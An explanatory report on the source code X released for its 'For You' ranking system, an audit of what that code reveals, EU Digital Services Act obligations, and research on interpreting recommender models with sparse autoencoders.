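On 10 January 2026, Musk promised that within seven days X would publish all the code that selects posts and ads, and that it would repeat this every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X released the code in a new repository on 20 January. According to Paul's *X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license*, the repository had about 100 files and just under 10,000 lines, compared with about 615,000 lines in the older one. Dataconomy reports that this time X left out the scoring weights, citing "security reasons". X's notes give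 15 May as the date of the next update, sixteen weeks later.

On 13 August X published the scoring weights after all, along with filters and details of the model's configuration. Kumari cites an estimate that this made the public code 10 to 15 times larger (*X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*). X still withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying bad actors could use them to get around the rules.

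Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said anyone could now look at the ranking code the platform uses every day. Readers cannot verify this because they cannot compare the public code with what runs on X's servers. In July Musk had promised to open the company's whole codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to make that comparison, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

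### An audit of the 2025 release

Bekavac and Mayer audited the September 2025 code. Such audits are rare; a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits found only one that had examined source code, and it concerned news apps.

Reading 615,000 lines from top to bottom would take too long and would still miss most of what shapes the feed, so the researchers worked backwards. They started with the code that assembles the "For You" feed and traced each decision to the components and data behind it. They recorded a dead end wherever running code depended on something X had not published. They also checked that the current feed could actually reach each component, and sorted the components into four classes:

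| Class | What a reader can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The rule and its settings | The filter that drops posts more than 48 hours old |
| II: dependent on settings | The rule, but not the values X uses | The factor that lowers posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
| III: interface only | The request to another service and the kind of answer it returns | Grok's labels for each post |
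| IV: opaque | Only a name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into retrieval |

Bekavac and Mayer trace a single reply to show how the classes mix in practice. The reply's author pays for X's blue checkmark, and the viewer does not follow the author.

1. A retrieval service finds the reply by merging about 35 sources of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Settings outside the code determine which sources run and how many posts each one supplies.
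2. Filters check that the reply is less than 48 hours old, is not a duplicate and is new to this viewer. These rules are fully visible.
3. The system attaches information from other services: the author's checkmark, a score for how well the post matches the viewer's interests and, if X has switched them on, Grok's labels.
4. Navi, a ranking model that X did not publish, predicts 15 kinds of engagement. The system combines the predictions using scoring weights that are also missing. It multiplies the result by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply.
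5. Four optional filters remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence.
6. The system inserts advertisements and account recommendations at fixed positions. It also adds a row of videos from a product whose code is missing.

X's published code lets a reader calculate only a little about how posts are ranked. It multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the post is a reply, and by 0.75 if it comes from an account the user doesn't follow. A reply from an unfollowed account therefore keeps 0.5625 of its score. To tie with an original post from a followed account, it must score about 1.78 times as high before these reductions. But X can override both factors without changing the code, so this ratio may be wrong for the live site.

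Outsiders cannot compute the score from the published code, because all 30 of its scoring weights default to zero. Someone who obtained Navi's predictions and ran the code with these defaults would get a score of zero for every post, and therefore no ranking.

The researchers found 13 points where they could not trace the published code any further. These included the ranking models, the live scoring weights, the definitions of Grok's labels and the switches that turn components on or off. They could read most of the simple filters, but not the components that matter most for choosing and ordering posts.

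Some of the published code no longer did anything, because X had left older code in place with each update. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to missing settings in files from 2023 that the feed no longer used. One of these settings had helped paying users' posts reach strangers, and others had controlled filters against posts from competitors. The researchers acknowledge that they would have reported mechanisms X no longer used if they had not checked which code could still run.

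The 2025 release included a second ranking model, Phoenix, which was off by default. By January 2026 a model of that name ranked the whole feed, and according to Musk, AI had taken over in November. Someone who relied on the default setting in the autumn of 2025 might therefore have spent months studying the wrong model.

The code can also leave the purpose of a component unclear. One of Grok's labels records whether a post leans left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for tracking, and Bekavac and Mayer found no published component that used it for ranking. But if X turns on a switch that is off by default, the system can log how many posts of each kind it served to each viewer. Bekavac and Mayer could not tell whether any unpublished service uses those counts.

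### From written rules to trained numbers

The audit did not cover the January 2026 repository, in which X changed the ranking model's input. The older system relied on hand-made features, numbers that engineers define because they expect them to help with prediction.

Twitter's reputation score is an example. It starts from PageRank, a measure of how well connected an account is to other well-connected accounts. The code converts the raw value $r$ to a whole number between 0 and 100:

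$$\text{reputation} = \text{round}(130 + 5.21 \ln r)$$

Results are limited to the range 0 to 100. An engineer can work out from this line alone that doubling an account's PageRank adds about 3.6 points, since 5.21 × ln 2 ≈ 3.6. Another rule penalises accounts that follow many people but have few followers. The older system was already partly opaque, because the engineer still would not know how much the ranking model relies on reputation, but she would know what the input meant.

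X's treatment of the blue checkmark shows how a preference can move from the code into the model. In March 2023 the code multiplied a paying author's score by 4 for viewers who followed the author and by 2 for those who did not. By September 2025 the code no longer contained these multipliers, but the ranking model received the checkmark as an input. The model could have learned to rank these authors' posts higher, rank them lower or ignore the checkmark, and a reader of the code could not tell which.

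The 2026 ranking model is a transformer adapted from Grok-1, a language model that xAI had already released. In the repository's README, X (2026) writes: "We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system." The model instead receives the user's recent history as a sequence of posts, authors and actions such as likes and replies. It uses this sequence to predict how the user will respond to each candidate post.

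The model represents each author by an embedding. In the small version that X has released, the table of author embeddings has a million rows. Two fixed formulas, called hash functions, each assign an author to a row, and the model combines the two rows. X has far more than a million accounts, so authors have to share rows. If 100 million accounts used the table, at least 100 would share each row on average. An engineer therefore can't look up a row and read off what the model has learned about one author, let alone find a number that means "pays for a checkmark". The model could still favour paying authors if their posts had attracted more replies in the training data.

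X kept some hand-written rules. Filters still remove old posts and posts containing muted words, and the system lowers the score of repeated posts by one author. In the summer of 2026, X also manually added a bonus for replies to friends, although the transformer was supposed to learn what was relevant to each user without such help.

An engineer can establish some facts about the new model by reading its code, without running a test. For example, a mask blocks all connections between posts while the transformer scores them in a batch, so a post's score depends on the user and the post but not on which other posts are in the batch. However, the engineer can't predict from the code which posts will get high scores.

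Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from a German media research institute, argues that earlier versions openly showed a preference for Musk's posts, and that biases towards right-wing extremist content are now built into the model. The proposed mechanism is plausible, since a model trained on likes and replies may favour accounts that are good at provoking them. But reading the code cannot confirm or rule out a preference that would exist only in the trained parameters. Testing for one would require repeating an experiment like that of Gauthier and colleagues on the new system.

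### What outsiders can run

In May 2026 X released a small trained model in addition to its code. According to *Phoenix*, X's description of this part of the repository, the company trained it on the same live engagement data as the model it uses on the platform. The platform model is larger and X continues to train it, whereas the public one is a snapshot. X describes the snapshot's design inconsistently in two documents. One lists four layers and embeddings of 128 numbers, and the other lists two layers and embeddings of 256.

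Anyone can download this model and rank posts with it, but the supplied data is about 537,000 sports posts from a six-hour period. The sample user has a history of three posts, one each about American football, basketball and ice hockey. A reader can learn a good deal about how the model works by editing that history and watching the predictions change, but can't use this to predict the feed of an actual X user.

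Roberg (2026), in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, found that the code for assembling the live feed referred to more than sixty named settings, including the scoring weights, in a module that X had not published. The older repository was also incomplete because X had left out the top-level files needed to build the whole system.

According to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), X gave outside researchers early access before the August release, and they trained and ran the Phoenix scoring system themselves. This is good evidence that the published training code works, but not that the researchers' model ranks posts as X's does, because the same code produces a different model when trained on different data.

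Fresh training data alone can reverse the order of two posts, as it did with the holiday photo and the parking complaint. A team that used X's code to train a model on data from the month before an election could therefore get a different ranking from a team that used data from a quiet month. Comparing the two teams' code would not reveal this difference, because the code is identical.

### What would remain hidden after full disclosure

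*What's missing* (2026), a guide to the August code, lists what X still withheld, including the live model's trained parameters, the prompts for the system that classifies posts, and several cut-off values that X had replaced with 9.99. The guide is anonymous, but its list fits X's statements that the live model is larger than the public one and that some of its moderation systems are private.

X can end this kind of secrecy when it wants to. It treated the scoring weights as a security matter in January and published them in August. If it also released the live parameters, outsiders would gain a lot, because they could run the real model instead of a small copy. But they still couldn't interpret it, because even the small ranking model has at least 384 million unlabeled numbers in its embedding tables.

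X's engineers are in the same position with the live model. The computer scientist John Thickstun, quoted by Dataconomy, said that decisions were moving "out of view or understanding of even the internal engineers". "Out of view" goes a little too far, since the engineers can inspect every parameter and run the model as often as they like. Their advantage over outsiders depends on the question:

| Question | Reader of the August 2026 code | X's engineers |
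|---|---|---|
| How many points does a predicted reply add? | Can look it up, if X uses the published value | Can look it up |
| Will a given user see a given post now? | Cannot tell | Can run the system and see |
| Does the model favour paying authors? | Cannot tell | Have to test it, for example by comparing scores for similar posts |
| What will the model favour after another month of training? | Cannot tell | Cannot know until they have trained it |

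In the 2025 system, Grok labelled each post once and the system stored the label. Because a language model can produce a different label when run again on the same post, an auditor with Grok's prompts and parameters might still not get the label that affected the feed. She would need the stored label itself, which is part of what Creel calls run transparency.

### The Digital Services Act

European law gives outsiders another way to obtain some of what X withholds. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places special duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union. Bekavac and Mayer set out the articles that matter for recommenders:

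- Article 27 requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language. "Parameters" here means the main criteria for choosing content, not the trained numbers in a neural network.
- Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections, public health or children. The law names the design of recommenders as a factor in these risks.
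- Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommender option that does not rely on profiling the user.
- Article 40 lets regulators demand an explanation of a recommender's design and logic. It also gives vetted researchers access to non-public data they need to study systemic risks.

A platform that uses a transformer can easily satisfy Article 27 without telling users much. X could truthfully write that the feed depends on what a person has liked, replied to and shared, but a user who read this would not know which posts her own history would bring up.

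In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA. One was the design of the blue checkmark, which suggests that X has verified an account when the user has only paid for a subscription. The others concerned X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The fine did not concern ranking. The Commission has also opened a formal investigation into the risks of Grok's deployment in the EU.

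Bekavac and Mayer argue that the code shows the checkmark is also a ranking issue, because the 2023 multipliers gave paying authors more reach. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues that posts boosted by a paid subscription should carry an advertising label. The released code does not show whether X still boosts paying authors' posts.

Evidence from code could also matter for liability. Under certain conditions, American and European law protect platforms from responsibility for what their users post, but Bekavac and Mayer point out that these protections don't cover a platform's own design decisions. If an audit traced a harm to a boost for paying accounts, for example, the platform would find it harder to blame its users. The boundary is still unsettled in the United States, where the Supreme Court declined in 2023 to decide whether the protection covers algorithmic recommendations.

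Researchers are making more requests for data under the DSA in 2026, but how much code they will get to see is unclear. Article 40 does not mention source code, though Bekavac and Mayer find nothing in its rules on researcher access that excludes it. Platforms usually meet their transparency duties with documentation, audit reports and access they negotiate with researchers.

Bekavac and Mayer suggest using their 13 dead ends as a list of requests. Some are for records that X could hand over, such as the live scoring weights, the switch settings, Grok's prompts and a sample of its stored labels. To find out how much the checkmark counts, they propose asking for the ranking model's scores for matched posts with the checkmark on and off. X would have to run the model to produce those scores.

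## Inside the model: reading a recommender's learned features

X's engineers can inspect every number in their ranking model, but the numbers have no labels to explain what they represent. Several research groups are trying to work out those labels. If they succeeded, an engineer could read what a recommender had learned about angry replies or authors who pay the platform, and might not need to experiment on users to find out. The groups have found patterns they can interpret in small recommenders and changed the recommendations by editing those patterns.

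### Why one number rarely has one meaning

Films in a catalogue differ in far more than 64 qualities, so an embedding of 64 numbers cannot give each quality its own number. According to the superposition hypothesis, summarised in *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025), a network can store more features than it has dimensions because only a few apply at any one time. A feature here is a pattern the network has learned, such as a taste for horror films, rather than a hand-made input like those X removed.

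Each feature corresponds to a direction in the embedding space. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, write a user's embedding $\mathbf{u}$ as

$$\mathbf{u} \approx \sum_k w_k \mathbf{d}_k$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_k$ is the direction for one pattern of behaviour, such as shopping for a dog, and $w_k$ is the share of the user's activity that follows it. The formula holds on average when the embedding is a simple mean over the items in a user's history. For deep networks it is an approximation that researchers must test.

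A recommender can represent three tastes with two numbers if it assigns gardening to (1, 0), horror to (−0.5, 0.87) and baking to (−0.5, −0.87). A user who divides her time equally between gardening and horror then has the embedding (0.25, 0.43). The first number is equally low for a pure horror fan and a pure baker, so it has no single meaning. Someone who has all three tastes equally gets (0, 0), the same as someone with no known tastes. The arrangement works only because most people have few of the tastes.

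### Rewriting an embedding as a list of features

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes the numbers inside the recommender, $x$, rewrites them as a longer list of feature strengths, $h$, in which most entries should be zero, and then rebuilds the original numbers as $\hat{x}$:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W'h + b'$$

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |h_j|$$

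ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $W'$ and the constants $b$ and $b'$ to make the loss $L$ small. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The second term penalises the total strength of all the features, and the researcher sets $\lambda$ to control how heavily. Each column of $W'$ is the direction of one feature.

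The penalty matters because several lists of strengths can rebuild the same embedding. Strengths of 0.5 for gardening, 0.5 for horror and 0 for baking give (0.25, 0.43), but so do 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. The penalty favours the first list because it adds up to 1.0 rather than 1.6, but this is the wrong choice if the user does bake a little.

### A science-fiction feature

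In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) labelled features and measured what happened when they changed them. They trained transformers on two public datasets, MovieLens-20M (films) and Music4All (songs), to predict the next item in a user's history. Their main model had three layers and represented each step of a history with 64 numbers. They trained the recommender on 60 per cent of the training users and an autoencoder with 2,048 features on the other 40 per cent. Neither network received genre information.

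To label the features, the team correlated each one's strength with each film genre and picked the best match. The average correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best single neurons in the original layer. Horror had the clearest feature (0.71) and crime the weakest (0.29). The features may have done better partly because there were 2,048 of them to choose from and only 64 neurons. Some features matched categories missing from the genre list, such as Japanese anime, films from the 1980s and the *Star Wars* series.

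A correlation does not show that the model uses a feature, so Klenitskiy and colleagues also set one feature to a chosen value, rebuilt the layer from the edited list and ran the rest of the model. Before the change, one user's recommendations were mostly action films and thrillers. When the science-fiction feature was set to 2, several new science-fiction films appeared. At 5, a value higher than almost any in the data, every film was science fiction, though many were also action films or thrillers. Across all test users, each of the five genres tested made up a steadily larger share of recommendations as its feature was raised.

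Turning a feature off worked less well. Another user's list consisted of science fiction, and setting the science fiction feature to zero removed only some of the films. To remove them all, the team had to set it to −2, a value the autoencoder never produces on its own. Other features may also have carried information about science fiction, or the user's taste for action and adventure may have led to the same films. An engineer who finds a feature at zero therefore can't conclude that the quality it represents won't affect the recommendations.

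Even without any editing, replacing the layer with its reconstruction costs some accuracy. The cost depends on $\lambda$. The accuracy score here is NDCG@10, which is higher when the film a user really watched next is near the top of the ten recommendations:

| $\lambda$ | Features active at once, on average | Variation explained | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 102 | 96% | 0.098 |
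| 0.2 | 29 | 85% | 0.095 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 68% | 0.087 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 34% | 0.058 |

The team used $\lambda = 0.1$, where the features matched genres best. At that setting, an engineer would have to read about 102 active features to understand one step of one user's history, which is more than the 64 numbers they replace. A list of nine would be manageable, but the model it describes is 13 per cent less accurate than the real one. Steering a feature to values between −2 and 2 lowered accuracy by less than 10 per cent in most cases, but stronger settings could lower it much more. These are all offline scores, so they have the same weaknesses as the tests at Booking.com and Netflix.

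The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find each genre from labelled examples. It matched the genres much better than the autoencoder did, with an average correlation of 0.7, and steered the recommendations about as well. An engineer who knows what she is looking for may therefore do as well with a probe. The autoencoder is more useful for finding patterns that nobody thought to look for.

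### How far to trust the labels

In *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (2025), Arviv, Elisha and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.5 name each feature from the items that activated it most, then checked the names against the dataset's genres. In one model, all of the top 50 films for the "Horror" feature were horror films. In another, only five of the top ten for "Crime" were crime films. The researchers attribute the low score to films that fit the theme but lack the genre tag, which is possible, but a wrong label would produce the same score.

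Arviv and colleagues found that an autoencoder can rebuild embeddings without preserving the recommendations. A small error in an embedding may greatly change the recommendations if it lies in a direction that decides the ranking. They therefore added a loss term that compares the recommender's predictions before and after reconstruction. Giving this term more weight brought the recommended lists closer to the originals, but too much weight made the features harder to interpret.

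With real data, nobody has a correct list of features to check the results against. Kozaczuk and colleagues at Amazon got around this by inventing 100,000 shoppers. They defined 75 patterns of behaviour, gave each shopper between two and six of them, and had a language model write the purchase histories. After training a transformer on these histories, they recovered 73 of the 75 patterns with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder was less good at measuring how much of each pattern a shopper had. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.58, while the best possible linear method, fitted with the true answers, scored 0.78. The invented shoppers followed the theory by design, so the test shows how well the method works if the theory is right.

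Critics of sparse autoencoders have found that, in language models, autoencoders with random, frozen feature directions can do as well as fully trained ones. On the Amazon team's synthetic data, a softer form of this random baseline did about as well as the trained version only when the embeddings had few dimensions. This answers the criticism for one artificial case, but the team did not repeat the comparison on real data.

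A single concept can also split across features. Klenitskiy and colleagues found one feature for the whole *Star Wars* series and others that responded almost exclusively to a single episode. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter, 2026) describes a related fault, absorption, in which a specialised feature takes over part of a general one. A "women's clothing" feature might stay at zero for summer dresses because a "summer dress" feature covers them. An auditor who tested only the general feature would underestimate how much the model relies on the concept of women's clothing.

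The choice of method can change the description entirely. Kozaczuk and colleagues used two methods to describe how the same model represented people who had watched the *Jurassic Park* films. The top five features from k-means, an older technique that groups similar users, all described kinds of comedy. The top five from the sparse autoencoder described action, thrillers, comedy, sequels and science fiction. The second list sounds more sensible for dinosaur films, but an engineer looking for unexpected behaviour can't reject a description just because it surprises her. When searching for audiences, the team also ignored features that the labelling model had named with low confidence. This makes searches more reliable but could hide patterns that people have no word for.

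Results differ between recommenders too. Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, trained 288 sparse autoencoders on film and music data. With ELSA, a simple linear recommender, 32 active features preserved about 95 per cent of the accuracy. With MultVAE, a deeper model, boosting the feature that best represented each tag failed completely as a way to steer recommendations, because many tags shared the same best feature. They write that this corrects the "over-optimistic conclusions" of earlier work. *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had already cautioned that the method does not guarantee features with one clean meaning.

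An imperfect feature can still be a useful lead on some questions, such as whether a model has inferred gender from other data. Alfasi and colleagues found features linked to women's products in a simple recommender trained on Amazon fashion data. Changing those features shifted the mix of men's and women's products but left most of each recommendation list intact. Features could also help with underspecification. For instance, they could show, before prices change, whether a hotel model had learned that a traveller likes low prices or likes being near the station. Being able to read what a model has inferred also threatens privacy. In a survey of American shoppers, the people whom Kozaczuk and colleagues ranked highest for having a new baby or moving house were on average about five times as likely as others to have reported that event.

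### Explanations for users and what-if audits

The reason a service displays next to a recommendation, such as "because you watched *Casablanca*", may have played no part in the ranking. Spišák and colleagues point out that most methods of explaining recommendations justify them afterwards instead of examining the model. Language models make these justifications easier to produce. Deldjoo, He and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendation with Generative Models*, expect language models to tell users why they received an item and what they could do to receive different ones. A fluent answer to the second question could still be false, and someone would have to change the user's history and run the recommender again to check it.

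Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, turn that check into an audit. They measure reachability, which is how likely a user can make a given recommendation by rating items differently. In its simplest form, for item $j$, it is

$$\text{reachability}(j) = \max_{o} \; P\big(j \text{ is recommended} \mid \text{do}(\text{ratings} = o)\big)$$

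The "do" means the auditor sets the ratings instead of waiting for the user to give them. Sharma and colleagues extend the measure to several rounds of recommendations. They also define stability as how little one user's recommendations change when other users change their ratings.

Trying every possible set of ratings would take far too long. An auditor with access to the model can instead use gradients to adjust the ratings step by step in the most effective direction. Gradients measure how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. An auditor without access can estimate the answer from the system's responses. In one set of experiments, a matrix-factorisation recommender let users steer their own recommendations more easily than a deep recurrent network did, but it also let other people's actions disturb those recommendations more.

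This audit could show whether a viewer with a homepage full of conspiracy videos could get cookery lessons there within five sessions. It would not show whether viewers try. Each method answers a different question:

| Method | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation shown to a user | What reason would make sense to this person? | Whether that reason affected the ranking |
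| Sparse autoencoder | What patterns does the model represent, and how does the list change if one is stronger? | Patterns without a clear label, and users' responses |
| Gradient-based audit | How far could a user, or other users, change the recommendations? | What people will choose to do |
| A/B test | How do people respond to a changed system? | Which part of the model caused the response |

### Recommenders that generate item codes

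Generative recommenders, such as Google's PLUM, generate the code of the item they recommend. *Where Reasoning Matters* (2026) traces the approach to a system called TIGER and names OneRec as an industrial version. X's transformer, by contrast, scores candidates that another component supplies.

In the design that *HASTE* (2026) describes, each item has a "semantic ID" of four codes, $s_0$ to $s_3$, which come from a representation of its content. Given a user's history $x$, the model generates the codes one after another, and the probability of an item is

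$$P(\text{item} \mid x) = \prod_{l=0}^{3} P(s_l \mid x, s_0, \dots, s_{l-1})$$

If the four probabilities are 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the item's probability is 0.06. If the first is 0.01, the item's probability can't exceed 0.01, however well the other codes fit.

Such models resemble language models, for which researchers first developed these uses of sparse autoencoders, so the method should carry over. But an engineer must now interpret two learned systems, the one that assigns the codes and the one that generates them. A video may fail to appear because the first system gave it the same code as unsuitable videos, and features describing the user's tastes would not reveal that.

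The codes assigned to products are also unpredictable. Wang and Li (2026), in *Understanding Semantic IDs*, tested eight ways to construct them on Amazon products. On average, a product's neighbours by code included only 32 per cent of its ten nearest neighbours in the original representation. Rewording a product's description changed its exact code in 38 per cent of cases, although the representation still identified the right product more than 99 per cent of the time. When TIGER generated the codes, it kept only 30 per cent of the correct products that had been plausible recommendations at the start. A seller could therefore change who sees a product just by rewording its description.

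### From small models to live platforms

The film recommender that Klenitskiy and colleagues examined is far smaller than Facebook's feed model, which has trillions of parameters. Describing a larger model takes a longer list of features, and the list alone does not determine the ranking, because later layers combine the features. Even 2,048 features form about 2.1 million pairs. An engineer has to run the model to find out what a combination does.

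A feature may also move, split or disappear each time a platform retrains its model. Kozaczuk and colleagues studied fixed snapshots and left changes over time to later work. A platform would have to find and check the features again after each major update, or show that the old labels still fit.

A perfect list of a recommender's learned features would still describe only what the model had learned from past behaviour. In 2018, Facebook's staff might have learned from such a list that their models associated political attacks with comments, but not how many more attacks a Polish party would write once it noticed the pattern. Arviv and colleagues strengthened one feature of Bob Dylan's embedding until he appeared among the top 30 recommendations for metal fans, but the edit does not show whether those fans would listen to him.

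No platform appears to have reported using sparse autoencoders to interpret or steer a recommender that serves real users. Companies may do so privately, but the published studies rely on public or synthetic data. *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions* (Vančura and Alves, 2026) builds interpretable features into ELSA, a recommender it describes as production-grade, and suggests using them to arrange homepages.

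The nearest live example used a sparse autoencoder to make retrieval more efficient, rather than to interpret the model's features. *The Future is Sparse* (2025) reports an A/B test for a media company with a catalogue on the order of 100 million items, in which the autoencoder compressed the item embeddings to a twelfth of their size. When the team showed users recommendations from the compressed version, the click-through rate fell by 1.35 per cent.
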